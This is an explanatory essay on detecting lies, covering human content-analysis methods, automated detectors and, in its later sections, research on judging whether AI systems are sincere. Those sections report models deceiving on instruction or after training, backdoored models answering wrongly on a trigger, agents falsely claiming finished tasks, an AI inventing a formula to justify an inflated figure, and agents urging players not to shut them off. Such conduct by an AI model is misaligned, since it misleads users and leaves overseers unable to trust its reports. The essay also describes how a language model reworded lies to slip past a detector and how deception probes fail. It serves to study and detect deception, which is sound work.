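Suppose two people have to account for their Saturday afternoon. Anna says, "My bike had a flat tire, so I took the number 12 bus to the library. The reading room upstairs was closed. I sat beside a hot radiator, and somebody kept humming. I bought a coffee with my card at about four. I can't remember which magazine I read first." Ben says, "I spent the afternoon at the library. It was quiet and I read for a few hours. I thought it would be a good way to relax. Then I had a coffee and went home."

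A coder might score them like this, assuming that the bus and the library have cameras.

| What the coder counts | Method | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | CBCA | 2 | 0 |
| Admitted gaps in memory | CBCA | 1 | 0 |
| Sights, sounds and other sensations | Reality monitoring | 2 | 1 |
| Times and places | Reality monitoring | 4 | 4 |
| Thoughts and reasoning (a sign of lying) | Reality monitoring | 0 | 1 |
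| Checkable details | Verifiability approach | 4 | 1 |

Anna looks more truthful on every row except times and places, where Ben's "a few hours" counts as much as her "about four". But if she made this trip a week earlier, she could tell the same story and lie only about the date. The last row counts details that someone could check, but nobody has checked them yet. Calling the library about the reading room might be more informative than the rest of the table.

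### How well the scores separate truths from lies

Oberlader and colleagues pooled 56 studies of CBCA and reality monitoring and found that true statements scored much higher than invented ones (g = 1.03, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples). The two methods did about equally well. If scores follow bell curves and half the statements are lies, a difference of this size means that the best possible cutoff would classify about 70% of statements correctly. Selective publication doesn't obviously explain the result, since unpublished studies found larger differences than published ones. But results varied greatly between studies, and a later meta-analysis found a considerably smaller effect.

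A court would care about which kind of errors a method makes as well as how many. Brennen and Magnussen report that, even if the larger estimate is right, a cutoff strict enough to catch 95% of lies would also class 75% of true statements as lies, and that a cutoff that wrongly rejected only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

The 70% figure is also probably too high for a human coder, because many researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on a set of statements and then reported its accuracy on those same statements. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that this adds about 12 percentage points, so accuracy would be about 58% without it.

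Studies of real criminal cases report higher accuracy, but they have a circularity problem. Researchers often treat a child's statement as true if the accused confessed. Oberlader and colleagues point out that a guilty man is more likely to confess when the child's statement is detailed and convincing. True but sparse statements may never produce a confession and so may be left out of the confirmed group. The statements that remain score high partly because of how researchers selected them.

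The verifiability approach predicts that truth tellers give more checkable details than liars, and that liars give more uncheckable ones. A meta-analysis with 28 comparisons found that truth tellers do give more checkable details, but liars don't give more uncheckable ones. The difference in checkable details is moderate (g = 0.49). Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) convert it to 59.7% correct in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. Most of the studies were small, and Nahari and her original collaborators worked on many of those with the largest effects.

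### Judging detail alone

Scoring 19 features takes training and time. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead told people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was, or how easily someone could check it.

Their first three studies used written alibis from Dutch students. The liars had just stolen an exam in a mock theft and claimed to have spent the time on campus like anyone else. Some judges rated how truthful each alibi was, using whatever cues they liked, and their ratings of lies and truths hardly differed. Other judges, who didn't know the study was about lying, rated only how detailed or only how checkable each alibi was. They rated the truths much higher than the lies (d was about 1).

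The researchers turned ratings into verdicts by finding the best cutoff in one study and applying it to the next. Verdicts based on detail were correct 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 69% to 70% for checkability and 50% to 52% for free judgment. This is a fairer test than most content methods have had, but the verdicts used the average rating of many judges, which is more reliable than any single person's.

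In the sixth study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and rated how much detail each person gave from 0 to 10. The rule was to believe anyone who scored six or more. The interviewers were right about 91% of truth tellers and 67% of liars, or 35 of the 44 people. With so few interviews, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 89%. To test whether any simple rule would work, a further study had some judges rate how much the speaker looked away, but those ratings barely distinguished lies from truths.

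Verschuere and colleagues also compared the rule of considering only detail with a longer checklist. Judges who followed the rule were right 58.9% of the time in one study and 66.4% in another, compared with 54.3% and 59.1% for judges who also considered emotion, complications and admitted gaps in memory. The researchers concluded that considering the extra cues made judgments less accurate.

That conclusion has held up less well than the rule itself. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Judges given a cutoff for detail were right 67% of the time, almost exactly as before, but those given the four-cue checklist were right 64.2% of the time. Judges who rated detail without a cutoff were right 62.4% of the time. So the cutoff seems to matter, and the advantage of using one cue instead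 of four is small, if it exists.

Judges who use the rule may still be influenced by demeanor when they can see the speaker. In three experiments reported in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) found that judges who used the rule were always more accurate than those who judged freely, and that video did not in itself reduce accuracy. But when truth tellers looked away and liars kept eye contact, judges using the rule were partly misled. Some of them evidently let the speaker's gaze affect how detailed they thought the story was.

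The rule can also make people worse at spotting lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, Arabic-speaking observers watched either a truthful or a deceptive interviewee. Only 23% of those told to look for detail recognized the deceptive one, compared with 43% of those not given the instruction. The results show that a talkative liar can mislead people who use the rule, but they seem to concern just one liar and one truth teller, so they can't show that it fails with Arabic speakers in general.

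### Cutoffs, topics and coaching

Verschuere's cutoff of six worked for students describing the previous 15 minutes, but Lob and colleagues call it an informed guess that splits the scale in half. Nobody knows what the cutoff should be for a burglary suspect or an insurance claimant. In *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (2021), Vrij, Palena and colleagues think the question can't be answered, because the amount of detail also depends on how talkative the person is and how much there was to describe.

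Experiments hide this problem because a judge who reads a dozen statements soon learns what counts as detailed in that set. A detective usually has one statement, and Brennen and Magnussen compare judging it to asking whether a single piece of string is long. They suggest having each judge make only one decision, or reanalyzing existing experiments using only each judge's first verdict.

Vrij, Palena and colleagues propose counting signs of lying as well as signs of truth. One sign of lying is a common-knowledge detail, which anyone could say about such an event, like Ben's remark that the library was quiet. Another is an excuse for having little to say, such as that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe. Liars produced more of both (d between 0.37 and 0.50), and truth tellers reported more complications (d between 0.51 and 0.62). An interviewer can also spot these while listening.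 By the researchers' count, a sentence about not finding a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance contains seven details but only one complication.

A statement with several complications and no excuses is better evidence of honesty than many details alone. But the meta-analysis covers a coding scheme that Vrij's own group introduced in 2017, and coders have some freedom in deciding what makes a situation more complicated. *Reproducibility in lie detection research (2025)*, which uses complications as its test case, warns that such flexibility can produce false positives.

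Oberlader and colleagues report that in some studies, familiarity with an event affected scores on Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), where higher scores suggest a true account, more than whether the speaker had experienced the event. A nurse who makes up a story about having an operation might therefore score higher than a patient who describes a real one.

Coders have almost nothing to assess in a short statement. "I didn't take it" contains no complications whether it is true or false. The same is true of an applicant's statement that she wants to build her career at the firm, because she is reporting an intention and has no event to remember. Verschuere and colleagues limit their claims to past events that truth tellers are able and willing to describe.

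Anyone can also learn the criteria. Liars who know that judges want detail can add some, and Verschuere and colleagues expect them to try harder when more is at stake. A liar can safely take details like the humming and the hot radiator from a real memory of another afternoon. Checkable details are harder to fake if somebody checks them, because a liar who claims to have paid by card won't have the receipt.

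### Knowing the situation and asking the right questions

Content is more useful to a judge who knows the situation it refers to. Blair, Levine and Shaw tested this in a series of experiments published in 2010. Judges with relevant background knowledge were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 57% for judges without it.

Levine often studies students who play a trivia game for money and get a chance to cheat while the experimenter is out of the room. An interviewer then asks whether they cheated. A judge who knows that the questions are nearly impossible has good reason to doubt a student who got most of them right and says he just knew the answers, which would otherwise sound like an ordinary denial.

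In 2014, Levine and colleagues had five experienced interrogators question such students directly. The interrogators were right in 97.8% of their 89 interviews, and students who watched a sample of these interviews were right 93.6% of the time. In an earlier demonstration, one expert made no mistakes in 33 interviews, and students who watched those were right 79.1% of the time.

These results are far above the usual 54%, but they measure something different. An interrogator can persuade a cheater to confess, and then no one has to detect a lie. Any confessions in the recordings would have made the viewers' task easy too. The experts also met the same situation repeatedly, so they knew when and how a student could have cheated and what he would have gained. A detective with a new case has to work all that out first, possibly from mistaken witnesses.

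The 75% figure is similarly limited because it depends on how revealing the background knowledge is. If judges had an answer sheet with the student's fingerprints on it, accuracy would approach 100%, and if they had only an irrelevant fact, it would stay near 54%. The experiments do establish that low accuracy isn't a fixed human limit. An employer who knows what a team leader at the applicant's old firm did all day is better placed to judge her story than a psychologist who has never heard of the firm.

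### Software as a judge

Software can do the coder's work on thousands of statements at once. Researchers usually give a program statements already labeled true or false, and it learns which words and patterns go with each label. Loconte, Festor and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 such programs and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, well above that of unaided people.

Unlike many CBCA studies, most of these studies tested programs on statements that weren't in their training data. But the test statements usually came from the same collection as the training statements, which can make the results misleading. About a quarter of the reports used a set of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from the travel site TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid online workers. A program can score well on these by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying. Only about an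 eighth of the reports used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify. When researchers tested programs on a different collection, predicted accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on average, and in some studies a program trained on one topic did no better than chance on another.

The programs also adapt poorly when lies are rare. If nine statements in ten belong to one group, Loconte, Festor and colleagues' model predicts that 83.6% of verdicts will be correct, whereas always choosing the larger group would be right 90% of the time.

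More advanced software hasn't helped much. Loconte, Festor and colleagues think that accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70% to 75%, since hand-coded methods have produced similar figures. The hand-coded figures depend heavily on favorable cutoffs, which weakens this evidence, but weak cues would limit any program. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, probably because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them on the task.

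In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested how well four language models could tell true statements from false ones. The 700 statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and denials of cheating. Each model received a summary of one of seven theories of deception and, in half the runs, passages from that theory's main publications. The models were right 54.6% of the time overall, almost exactly as often as people, and called 58% of the statements true. Adding the passages made no difference to accuracy.

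The choice of theory greatly affected how often the models judged statements to be true. The rate was 88% with truth-default theory and only 32% with the verifiability approach. Accuracy varied much less, from 51% to 59%, and was highest with a theory about details and complications. In effect, each theory set the models' default answer for when they couldn't tell. A company could make the same model seem gullible or suspicious by changing its instructions, without making it any better at recognizing lies.

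Accuracy also varied by topic. On one set of cheating interviews, it ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. In an earlier study by Miah and colleagues, a language model reached nearly 80% on court testimony but was only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Two of Markowitz and Levine's four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024, and none of the four was given labeled examples. Stronger models might do better, though they would still have only the words of a short statement to judge.

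### Rewording a lie to fool the software

A person who knows that a program will assess his statement can reword it first. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained a program on about 4,500 personal stories until it classified 78% of new ones correctly. They then asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to reword stories that the program had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The aim was to change the program's classification while keeping the story's meaning and approximate length. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the program's confidence after each one.

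| Attempt to change the verdict | People succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The language model made 54% of lies look true on its first attempt, which matters because real suspects seldom get ten tries with feedback. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning lies, 35% of the lies still passed as true. Pfründer and colleagues warn that a translation or summary might have the same effect. A police officer who tidies up a suspect's statement before feeding it to a lie-detection program could clear him by accident.

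The results for people fit the lens-model finding that people respond to better cues than the ones they name. To make a true statement look false, they removed sensory detail and added words about thinking, as reality monitoring would suggest. Still, the researchers tried to fool only one program, and people may have found its particular weaknesses by chance.

### When people overrule the software

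Courts and employers are unlikely to let a program decide whether someone is lying, so its value also depends on how people use its advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people ten statements each, about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a verdict from a supposed AI system, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful. Because the system was fictitious, the researchers could set its accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for others. They told each participant the accuracy figure.

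People moved the system's accusations an average of 19 points toward "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" verdicts only 5 points toward "deceptive." They moved accusations further when the system was more confident, partly because the scale is bounded. If the system's score is near the deceptive end, a person who ignores it will almost always give a score much closer to the truthful end. The scale doesn't explain why people resisted accusations so much more than reassurance. That difference looks like the ordinary reluctance to call someone a liar.

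That reluctance lowered people's accuracy when the system was good. A standard measure of how well someone tells truths from lies is the chance that they rate a randomly chosen truth as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate system scored 90% alone, but people advised by it scored only 76%. With the poor system, people scored about the same as the system itself, 57% against 54%. The ratings of people who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies differed most from the system's.

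People would have been right to defer to a system with 89% accuracy, but no software described here comes close to that on unfamiliar material. If only one statement in ten were a lie, most of the accusations made by a program that is right 74% of the time would be false, so doubting it is sensible. In a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who had chosen to consult a program followed its accusations most readily. Employers who pay for such software have also chosen to consult it, so they may be just as ready to follow its accusations.

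## Judging whether an AI is sincere

When a chatbot writes "I've checked the figures" or "I'm here for you", people may judge its sincerity as they would a person's. But sincerity means saying what one believes, and researchers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. Most experiments use a working definition. If a model consistently gives one answer when it has no reason to answer differently, but gives the opposite answer under some instruction or pressure, researchers count the second answer as a lie. This works fairly well for matters of fact but helps little with expressions of concern, which have no neutral version to compare them with.

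### Warmth and confidence as products of training

Many of the cues people look for in a human liar are absent from a chatbot. According to leakage theory, a liar's body may reveal a feeling the liar wants to hide. Text on a screen has no gaze or posture, and when a separate program reads the text aloud, any tremor in the voice comes from that program. These are inferences from how the systems work, and they don't settle whether a model's wording can reveal insincerity.

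People tend to believe human speakers who seem pleasant, and developers can train a model to sound warm in its wording. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models this way in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as giving medical advice. They also endorsed users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad.

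Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that training a model to sound warmer is what makes it less accurate. They retrained three small models on public ChatGPT conversations, with the replies either unchanged or rewritten to sound warmer. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 59% after the warm version, but it fell to 55% after the original version too, so the retraining itself caused much of the decline. Only the warm version raised the model's score for empathy. Whatever the cause of the decline, developers can evidently change how caring a model sounds without making it more accurate. A warm tone therefore reflects how the model was trained and is poor evidence that a particular answer is true.

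A model's stated confidence is just as adjustable. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. For a sincere speaker, the two usually go together. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-32B, to give false answers that sounded honest, it rated their likelihood of being correct at 0.07 out of 1 and its ability to defend them at 0.44. When they also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, its rating for defending the answers rose to 0.85, while its rating for their being correct fell slightly to 0.05.

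Readers respond to the kind of confidence that instructions can raise. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, which the model had rated by how easy they were to defend. Without seeing the ratings, the volunteers were more willing to follow the answer rated easier to defend in 78% of pairs. Those answers may also have been better written, so the comparison doesn't isolate confidence. Among human speakers, sounding uncertain is a weak cue to lying but one of the better ones, and a company could remove it from a chatbot with one line of instructions.

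This is again an inference, but a popular chatbot could mislead more people than a smooth human liar, who deceives only the people he meets. The chatbot has much the same manner with everyone who uses it, so if that manner inspires more trust than it should, it misleads them all in the same direction. Learning a model's usual manner is also less useful than learning a friend's, because the next version may sound different.

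### Finding the deceptive agent

At least one large study has tested how well people judge an AI's sincerity. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game played at an Italian science festival. Each player read a short case file, such as one about an offensive e-mail sent from the festival's account, and then questioned two AI agents in writing. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was instructed to answer truthfully, and the other was allowed, but not required, to deceive. Both were also instructed to convince the player to keep them switched on, so the honest agent had as much reason to seem sincere as the other. After asking each agent at most four questions, the player chose which one to shut off.

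Players identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. The true rate is probably between about 52% and 61%, slightly above guessing. Players did worst (46.7%) in a story where the deceptive agent also had to impersonate a superhero, but the differences between stories could be due to chance.

This result looks a little better than the usual 54% for human speakers, but comparing two speakers is easier than judging one. If each agent leaves an impression of deceptiveness that varies independently of the other's, the signal detection measure from earlier works out as

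d′ = √2 × z(0.566) = 1.41 × 0.166 = 0.24

which is the average Bond and DePaulo found for people judging people. The match is partly luck, since the players could ask questions and most judges of human speakers could not. Still, nothing here suggests that people are much better or worse at this with a machine.

The two agents' answers differed in ways that could have helped players tell them apart. The deceptive agent asked the player an average of 0.36 questions per answer, compared with 0.12 for the truthful agent. It used hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent, and its answers were slightly shorter, at 71 words against 75. A simple statistical classifier that used these features and trailing dots correctly identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games. Always choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right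 in 60.8% of games.

Candussio and colleagues conclude that players ignored the most useful signal. The players' questions suggest that they were paying attention to content. They asked both agents similar questions in 65% of games and asked about specific facts of the case in 43%, but neither tactic was associated with higher accuracy. Players who accused an agent outright were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for the rest, perhaps because an accusation gives the agent an opening for a good denial, or because players resorted to accusations when they were stuck.

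The comparison somewhat favors the classifier. It learned from hundreds of games whose answers the researchers already knew, and they tested it on other games with the same model, stories and instructions. A festival visitor playing once had no way to learn that this particular agent dodged questions by asking its own. On the same assumption of independence, 75.6% accuracy in choosing between two agents corresponds to about 69% in judging one agent alone, close to the 68% that Hartwig and Bond estimated for formulas applied to new statements made by people. The signs the classifier used may also be specific to GPT-4.1 under these instructions. OpenAI released that model in 2025, and nobody has shown that the strongest models of late 2026 hedge more when they deceive, or that GPT-4.1 would do so in another role.

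The game also leaves out most of what makes insincerity hard to notice. Its agent deceived because the designers had assigned it that role. Players knew that exactly one of the two was the deceiver and had to pick one, so truth bias couldn't lead them to trust both. Someone talking to a single chatbot with no such warning would first have to become suspicious.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared AI and human deceivers more directly, using the party game Mafia, in which two secret killers try to pass as ordinary townspeople. An AI judge read transcripts and named at least one killer 52% of the time when the players were copies of GPT-4o (about 38% expected by guessing) and 59% of the time when they were people (about 40% expected). The researchers take the lower rate for GPT-4o as a sign that models deceive better than humans. The gap may well be due to chance,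 since there were 35 AI games and 28 human ones. The AI players also wrote about 110 words per message while the people wrote six, and no human judged either set of transcripts.

### Trust that starts high

Surveys suggest that most people tell few lies, but nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots. In experiments by Asad and colleagues, models that had not been told to lie still gave deceptive answers between 8% and 57% of the time in two sets of scenarios, and almost never in a third. But researchers wrote the first two sets to put models under pressure, so those rates can't be used to estimate how often models deceive users in ordinary conversations. Unlike people's rate of lying, a model's could also change overnight for millions of users when a developer changes its instructions.

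Without a base rate, nobody can calculate how far to trust a chatbot, so it matters how much people trust it at first and whether they adjust that trust with experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. In the third, 420 students answered 30 tricky questions about physics, logic and similar subjects. About half of them then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with one group of students and always for the wrong answer with another. In the fifth, it tried to talk students in both groups out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of.

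| How often the assistant changed the student's mind in the last conversation | Assistant right in the first four | Assistant wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers came to discount an assistant that was always wrong. Among students without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no noticeable effect on its influence. It persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the helpful assistant, but that gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser. In an earlier experiment without feedback, in which the last question was one that students felt unsure about, the two kinds of assistant persuaded them 89% and 90% of the time.

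Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Other students saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" with its recommended answer. Across all conditions, students changed their minds 17% of the time after a hint and 42% of the time after a conversation.

These figures measure how much students relied on the assistant, not whether they thought it was honest. A student may give in because she trusts the assistant, or because she suspects it but can't find the flaw in its argument. She may also think it sincere but mistaken. Jones and colleagues asked about this in their first experiment, where every student received feedback. On a seven-point scale, students whose assistant had been wrong throughout the first four conversations rated it about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7) as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers (5.9). It had been given such instructions,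 and could have answered correctly without them. So students learned from feedback that the assistant was unreliable, but they couldn't tell whether it was ignorant or misleading them on purpose.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. It already led in the first conversation, before either had a record, and a good record then helped the model more than it helped the people. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up from nothing. This resembles the truth default, but that is an inference, because nobody asked the students what they were thinking about honesty at the time.

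The human advisers make a useful contrast because the experimenters made some of them argue against their original answer. When the assigned answer was false, these advisers succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 43% for advisers who had originally chosen it. When the assigned answer was true, advisers who had originally rejected it did better than those who had chosen it (74% against 56%). Because arguing against their original answer hurt advisers in one case and helped them in the other, something about the arguments is a likelier explanation than insincerity showing through. Over all the final conversations, it made no difference whether advisers argued for their own answer.

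Longer contact doesn't necessarily raise suspicion. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one a language model instructed never to admit it was an AI. Participants came to trust the model and spoke warmly of it. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Apparently they had either noticed oddities and explained them away, or reinterpreted them afterward. The announcement also made the problem much easier, because participants then only had to choose between two partners.

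### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Governments can require chatbot providers to give the kind of warning that triggers suspicion. Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has required providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure helps. In the last week of July, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim.

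| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent label identifying it as AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the label alone, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. Learning the AI's purpose halved the effect. People who had seen the instructions also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

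However, the trial didn't test whether the warning made anyone a better judge. The chatbot may have said many true things, so people who resisted it after the warning may have rejected good arguments along with bad ones, much as a suspicious detective also disbelieves truthful people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that people may get used to such notices. They add that a notice's accuracy depends on the honesty of the company or campaign that writes it, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

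### Checking claims against records

Of the methods that work on people, comparing an account with outside facts should carry over best, because it doesn't depend on the speaker being nervous. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to test its software. A manager could ask the agent which tests it ran and what each one found, then compare the answers with a log that the agent hasn't seen and can't edit. Guilty suspects contradict withheld evidence more than innocent ones do, but there seems to be no direct test of whether deceptive models do so more than honest ones. One reason for doubt is that an honest model may also describe its own work wrongly. A mock suspect seldom forgets which shop he visited ten minutes ago, but a language model can, without trying to hide anything, produce a plausible list of tests it never ran. A contradiction would then show that the report is false but reveal little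 about why.

To judge whether an AI agent has done what it says, such as booking a flight, checking the record for the booking matters more than reading the conversation carefully. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, in which an agent reports finishing a task that it hasn't finished. Five AI models read transcripts and tried to distinguish false successes from real ones. None scored above 65% on the ranking measure used earlier for people advised by lie-detection software, where guessing scores 50%. Giving the models the complete task description didn't help. They seemed to treat a long, complicated series of actions as proof of completion, even if none of the actions had changed the data. They also rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more like failures than runs in which it falsely claimed success, so an agent graded by these models would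 score better by claiming success than by admitting failure.

AI judges can do better when the record contains something definite to check. In *LH-Deception* (2025), an AI auditor reviewed 16 rounds of work by another AI and agreed with a human expert on 15. It treated a small arithmetic slip as an honest error, but called it falsification when the other AI reported a key number ten times too high and cited a false formula to justify it. One expert and one sequence of work are far too little to establish how accurate the auditor is, but this is the right distinction to look for, because an invented justification makes a wrong figure harder to explain as an honest error.

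### Asking a fresh copy

Detectives interview accomplices separately so that they can't coordinate their stories. With a language model, an interviewer can go further and put the question to a new copy that has no memory of the first conversation. Asad and colleagues tried a version of this by showing models the original question and their own earlier answer, without the instructions they had been following, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. Even when nobody had told the models to lie, they gave their deceptive answers average probabilities between 0.16 and 0.56, and their other answers between 0.77 and 0.81.

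The question doesn't always need to go to a fresh copy of the model. Asking Qwen3-32B to say in the same reply how likely its answer was to be true separated deceptive from honest answers, scoring 86% to 88% on the ranking measure used above. The scores for another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, were 72% and 83%. Asking how well it could defend the answer worked less well for Qwen. Interviewers should therefore ask a model whether its claim is true rather than whether it stands by the claim.

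Another AI had labeled the answers as deceptive or not, partly by comparing them with the correct answers, though its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. The method can also fail completely. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be true. For one of them, no measure of confidence distinguished false answers from true ones better than chance.

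A fresh copy of a model can't independently check the first copy's answers, because both went through the same training. If training has instilled a falsehood in all contexts, every copy will repeat it. The trigger models are easier to detect in principle, because they answered at least 90% of questions correctly when the trigger was absent. Asking the same question in many different wordings, under different names and at different times of day, might expose them even if the questioner doesn't know the trigger. This is an inference from how the models behaved, and the method would require far more than one extra question.

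### Detectors that read internal activity

Researchers with access to a language model's network can record the numbers it computes to produce each word. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to these numbers, that predicts whether the model's answer is a lie. Nothing similar is available for judging a job applicant. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had small models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and their best probes distinguished the two kinds of argument more than 90% of the time. The researchers doubt, however, that a model arguing for a wrong answer on request is really deceiving anyone.

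Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested that doubt at Britain's AI Security Institute. They compared lies prompted by an instruction with lies learned through training. The second kind is closer to how a deployed model might come to conceal something. One trained model, for example, assumed that its user was a woman. When she asked it to translate a sentence about herself into French, it used feminine forms, but it denied knowing her gender when she asked directly. The translation request works like the unexpected questions that interviewers ask human suspects, because it reveals an assumption that the model otherwise denies.

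Three of their detectors used information from inside the model.

| What the detector used | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Internal activity while answering "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| The model's leanings on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

The figures average accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three detectors were useless on lies the models had been trained to tell. The follow-up question still helped somewhat, but only through the internal activity behind the reply, because the replies themselves were mostly further denials. A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, reached 82%. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief,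 which made these lies easier to detect. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, though the researchers could show this only for lies told on instruction.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues later found an error in the code that set the cutoff, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73%. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, even this probe's alarms would be false about 93% of the time. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they might still contribute to a wider audit.

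*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its ordinary helpful self. Most of the earlier probes at first seemed to detect these lies. But every false answer came with an instruction to play a character and every true one came without it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. When true and false answers followed the same instruction, the "did you lie?" probe fell from 90% to 33% on the ranking measure, meaning it usually rated the falsehood as more honest than the truth.

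A second test suggests why. The researchers asked the model for a sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then gave the probes a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception had ranked truths and lies backward in the first role-play test. Apparently the probes had learned to detect obedience, because obedience and truthfulness usually went together in their training examples. Human judges make a similar mistake when they take nervousness as a sign of lying.

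Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe from examples in which the model was instructed to answer wrongly, so it could not both tell the truth and obey. The probe scored 98% in the harder role-play test and never fell below 90% on any of three models. The improvement came from better examples rather than a more elaborate formula. The team tested the probe only on single questions and on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and they expect to find other patterns that still mislead it.

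### From a false statement to a motive

Even a perfect detector of false statements wouldn't establish that a model meant to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare the problem with deception in animals and people. A stick insect fools predators with its body, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. Only the poker player has the kind of motive that matters for sincerity, and one observation of a model is seldom enough to tell which kind of deception it shows. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so without any aim of changing what Alice believes.

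The researchers' examples show how easily an AI's apparent motive to deceive can disappear on inspection. In one test, a user claimed that a correct answer to a biology question would help him build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm. But it often then explained that it had answered wrongly on purpose, which nobody trying to fool the user would do. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who assures the president that no documents are missing. It described the guard's rigid posture and racing pulse as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction at the user's request. In a third test, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept insisting on this under questioning. It dropped the claim far more readily when they had told it to *pretend*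 to be Qwen. The researchers suggest that the first instruction changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim was false but sincere.

Smith and colleagues recommend looking for a motive by changing the situation and checking whether the behavior changes too. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden and keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a habit. A model that stops slanting its answers when told that the listener already knows the truth is more likely to be deceiving on purpose, as a poker player does when bluffing. Researchers can repeat such tests thousands of times on identical copies of a model, which they can't do with a person. They could use the same approach when a model says "I'm here for you", by testing whether it helps just as carefully when told that the user is about to cancel or that nobody will read the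 conversation.

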